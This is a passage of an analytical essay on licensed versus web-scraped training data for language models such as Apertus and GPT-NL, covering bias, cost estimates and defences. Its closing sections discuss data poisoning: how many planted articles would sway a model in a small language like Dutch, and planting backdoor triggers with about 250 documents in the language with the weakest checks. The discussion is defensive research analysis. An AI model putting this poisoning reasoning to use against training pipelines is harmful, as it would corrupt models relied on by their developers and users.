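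An engineer quoted in Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Missing websites are unlikely to explain most of that gap, because Fan and colleagues lost little by removing them. Apertus used about 40 per cent of its training text for languages other than English, and its larger version beat every model in the comparison on a multilingual test of common sense.

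The Swiss supercomputing centre, CSCS (2026), dates the release of Apertus 1.5 to 24 July 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the larger version was trained on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller one on another 4 trillion. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), one of the project's leaders says that it is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so the gap between Apertus and the best current models of these sizes is probably wider than the 2025 scores suggest.

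GPT-NL depends much more on suppliers' consent, but its results are harder to judge. A test version has been in use since February 2026, and a public one is expected at the end of the year, according to CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL*. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* quotes the project as saying that the model summarises text better than older models such as GPT-3, but this is a weak comparison because GPT-3 came out in 2020. However, the government gave the whole project only €13.5 million, according to CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026), and a better-funded project could have trained a better model on the same text.

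Most developers with access to a licensed archive add it to their other training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model whose makers bought text from the German press database Genios. The Genios text made up 1.3 per cent of the tokens in the first phase of training, and almost all the rest came from public datasets.

### Missing subjects and languages

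Average test scores don't show what a collection lacks. Kandpal and colleagues attribute Comma's weak results on HellaSwag to a shortage of personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport. People seldom put open licences on hobby blogs, and AI companies seldom buy the rights to them. By contrast, the Common Pile contains a great deal of science, and one collection of research papers supplies 27 per cent of the training mix.

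News made up 0.04 per cent of the mix, even after six repeats, and came from only 20 outlets. Several are respected, such as Global Voices and the exiled Russian newspaper Meduza, but the list also includes Tasnim, an Iranian agency close to the Revolutionary Guards. A rule that admits only openly licensed news favours government-backed outlets, which can afford to give their articles away, over most newspapers, which need to sell theirs. With so few outlets, each can supply a noticeable part of the model's training text on current affairs.

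Commercially licensed text has a different bias. Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* argues that news archives and public records, however large, cannot match the open web's range of subjects and styles. Sag makes a similar point about The New York Times. Even if the newspaper published for 316,000 years, a model trained only on its articles would have seen very few recipes in dialect, arguments between neighbours or misspelled requests for help like those many people send to chatbots.

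The Brookings commentary lists regional broadcasters and ethnic and indigenous media among the outlets that have no deals. It also cites a study for the European Parliament, which warns that voluntary licensing leads to selective deals, and so to biased and incomplete datasets. The study recommends a licence set by law, with a regulator deciding the royalties, so that developers could use everything and pay everyone for it. As Brookings presents it, the warning rests on an economic argument about incentives and not on measurements of any corpus. It fits what is known about the deals, but because these mostly add to scraped text rather than replace it, their bias does less harm.

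For most languages, there may be no one to license text from. The Netherlands has a publishers' association that could license most of the national press in one deal, but Apertus trained on web-crawled text in 1,811 languages, many of which have no newspaper industry. A licensed corpus would contain almost nothing in those languages, and a model trained on it presumably could not use them.

### What it would cost to buy or write the text

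Companies that disclose the price of a deal hardly ever disclose how many tokens it covers, so any price per token needs an assumption. Quartz gives the value of Amazon's agreement with The New York Times as $20 million to $25 million a year. Taking the middle of that range, and the 47 million tokens a year that Sag's figure implies, Amazon is paying

$22.5 million / 0.047 billion ≈ $470 million per billion tokens

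if it gets only one year's articles. If it also gets 175 years of archives, the price falls to about $2.7 million per billion. The range is so wide because the size of the archive matters more than anything else. The fee also pays for showing excerpts in Alexa, so the part that pays for training is smaller.

For comparison, Anthropic's settlement with authors and publishers came to about $3,000 a work. If an average book has 100,000 words, or 133,000 tokens, that is $23 million per billion tokens, though the money was compensation, not a price agreed beforehand. If contracted workers earn $10 an hour and write 500 words in that time, a billion tokens would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million.

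| Basis of the price | Per billion tokens | For 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The Times, one year's articles | $470 million | $7 trillion |
| The Times, with 175 years of archives | $2.7 million | $41 billion |
| Anthropic's settlement, per book | $23 million | $340 billion |
| Writing to order at $10 an hour | $15 million | $225 billion |

The last column is an extrapolation, and no market would support its prices. Famous publishers charge for their names and for dropping the threat of a lawsuit, so sellers of ordinary text could not get nearly as much. Still, even at the lowest figure, $2.7 million per billion tokens, the 6 trillion tokens for a model of 30 billion parameters would cost $16 billion, while the computing might cost $1.5 million.

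Kandpal and Raffel estimated in 2025 that paying the people who wrote models' training data would cost billions of dollars, even at conservatively low wages, according to a paper by Kandpal and colleagues that cites the result. The calculation above also gives billions of dollars for a corpus of a few hundred billion tokens, about what GPT-3 had, and much more for a modern one. Labour may be a bigger obstacle than money. Writing 15 trillion tokens in a year would take more than 11 million people working full time. If some of them pasted in chatbot answers, as workers on Mechanical Turk did, the developer would be paying for AI-written text that it could have generated itself.

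Replacing scraped text is affordable for fine-tuning. Ten thousand examples of 500 tokens each would cost $75,000 at the same rate, or $750,000 if doctors and lawyers wrote them for $100 an hour. AI companies already buy much of this text. Because an attack at this stage needs so few poisoned examples, checking the writers would be well worth the money.

GPT-NL shows that publishers do not always insist on such prices. Its entire public budget is less than Amazon pays the Times in a year, so it cannot have paid the Dutch press comparable fees. Publishers might be less generous to a large American company.

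### Variety as a defence

Leaving out scraped web text also removes many independent accounts of the same events, which could help defend a model against false reports. A false report in a licensed archive should do less harm if the training data also includes local blogs and a residents' forum that contradict it.

This reasoning applies to share-dependent attacks, and so far it rests more on argument than on experiment. It gets some indirect support from the finding that models learn consistent errors more readily than random ones, which suggests that a hundred newspapers making different mistakes should do less damage than a hundred copies of one mistake. Fan and colleagues' result on altered claims also supports it, since models trained without the blocked sites were easier to mislead. But that test used trick questions and did not involve planting false documents in the training data.

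Republished articles do not add to this variety. They help if the original was accurate, but do harm if someone altered it before it was republished.

Variety should matter most in small languages, because they have fewer honest articles to outweigh false ones. Suppose that one token in 100,000 concerns some local dispute and that an attacker must write a fifth of the text about it to succeed. A corpus with 5 trillion tokens of English would contain 100,000 honest articles of 500 tokens on the dispute, so the attacker would need to add 25,000. A corpus with 36 billion tokens of Dutch would contain 720, so the attacker would need to add 180. The Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and could easily produce that many. If licensed archives doubled the amount of Dutch text, the attacker would need 360.

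These figures are based on the assumption that a model learns about the dispute only from Dutch text, which may be too pessimistic. Nezhurina and colleagues found that a model trained on a mainly English corpus did well on translated exam questions in several other languages. The possible reasons they give include transfer from English and foreign text that the language filter missed. Transfer would let English reporting correct a falsehood in Dutch, but only for subjects that English speakers write about. Transfer might also carry the falsehood into English.

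More sources also give more ways in to an attacker who needs only a fixed number of documents. A developer that adds a language for variety adds websites that perhaps nobody on its staff can read. Quality filters also work less well in such languages, because developers have far fewer examples of good writing to train them on. The trigger for a backdoor can be in any language, so someone planting 250 documents could choose the language with the weakest checks. A corpus in 1,811 languages is therefore more exposed to this kind of attack than one in Dutch and English.

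How well 250 poisoned documents work in a commercial-scale corpus is still unknown, but researchers may be able to find out from Apertus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues added artificial text to its pretraining data for research on poisoning and memorisation, and published that text along with the models. The pretraining data contains 15 trillion tokens, almost 60 times as many as the largest corpus in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so researchers can look for the effects of known planted text at close to commercial scale.
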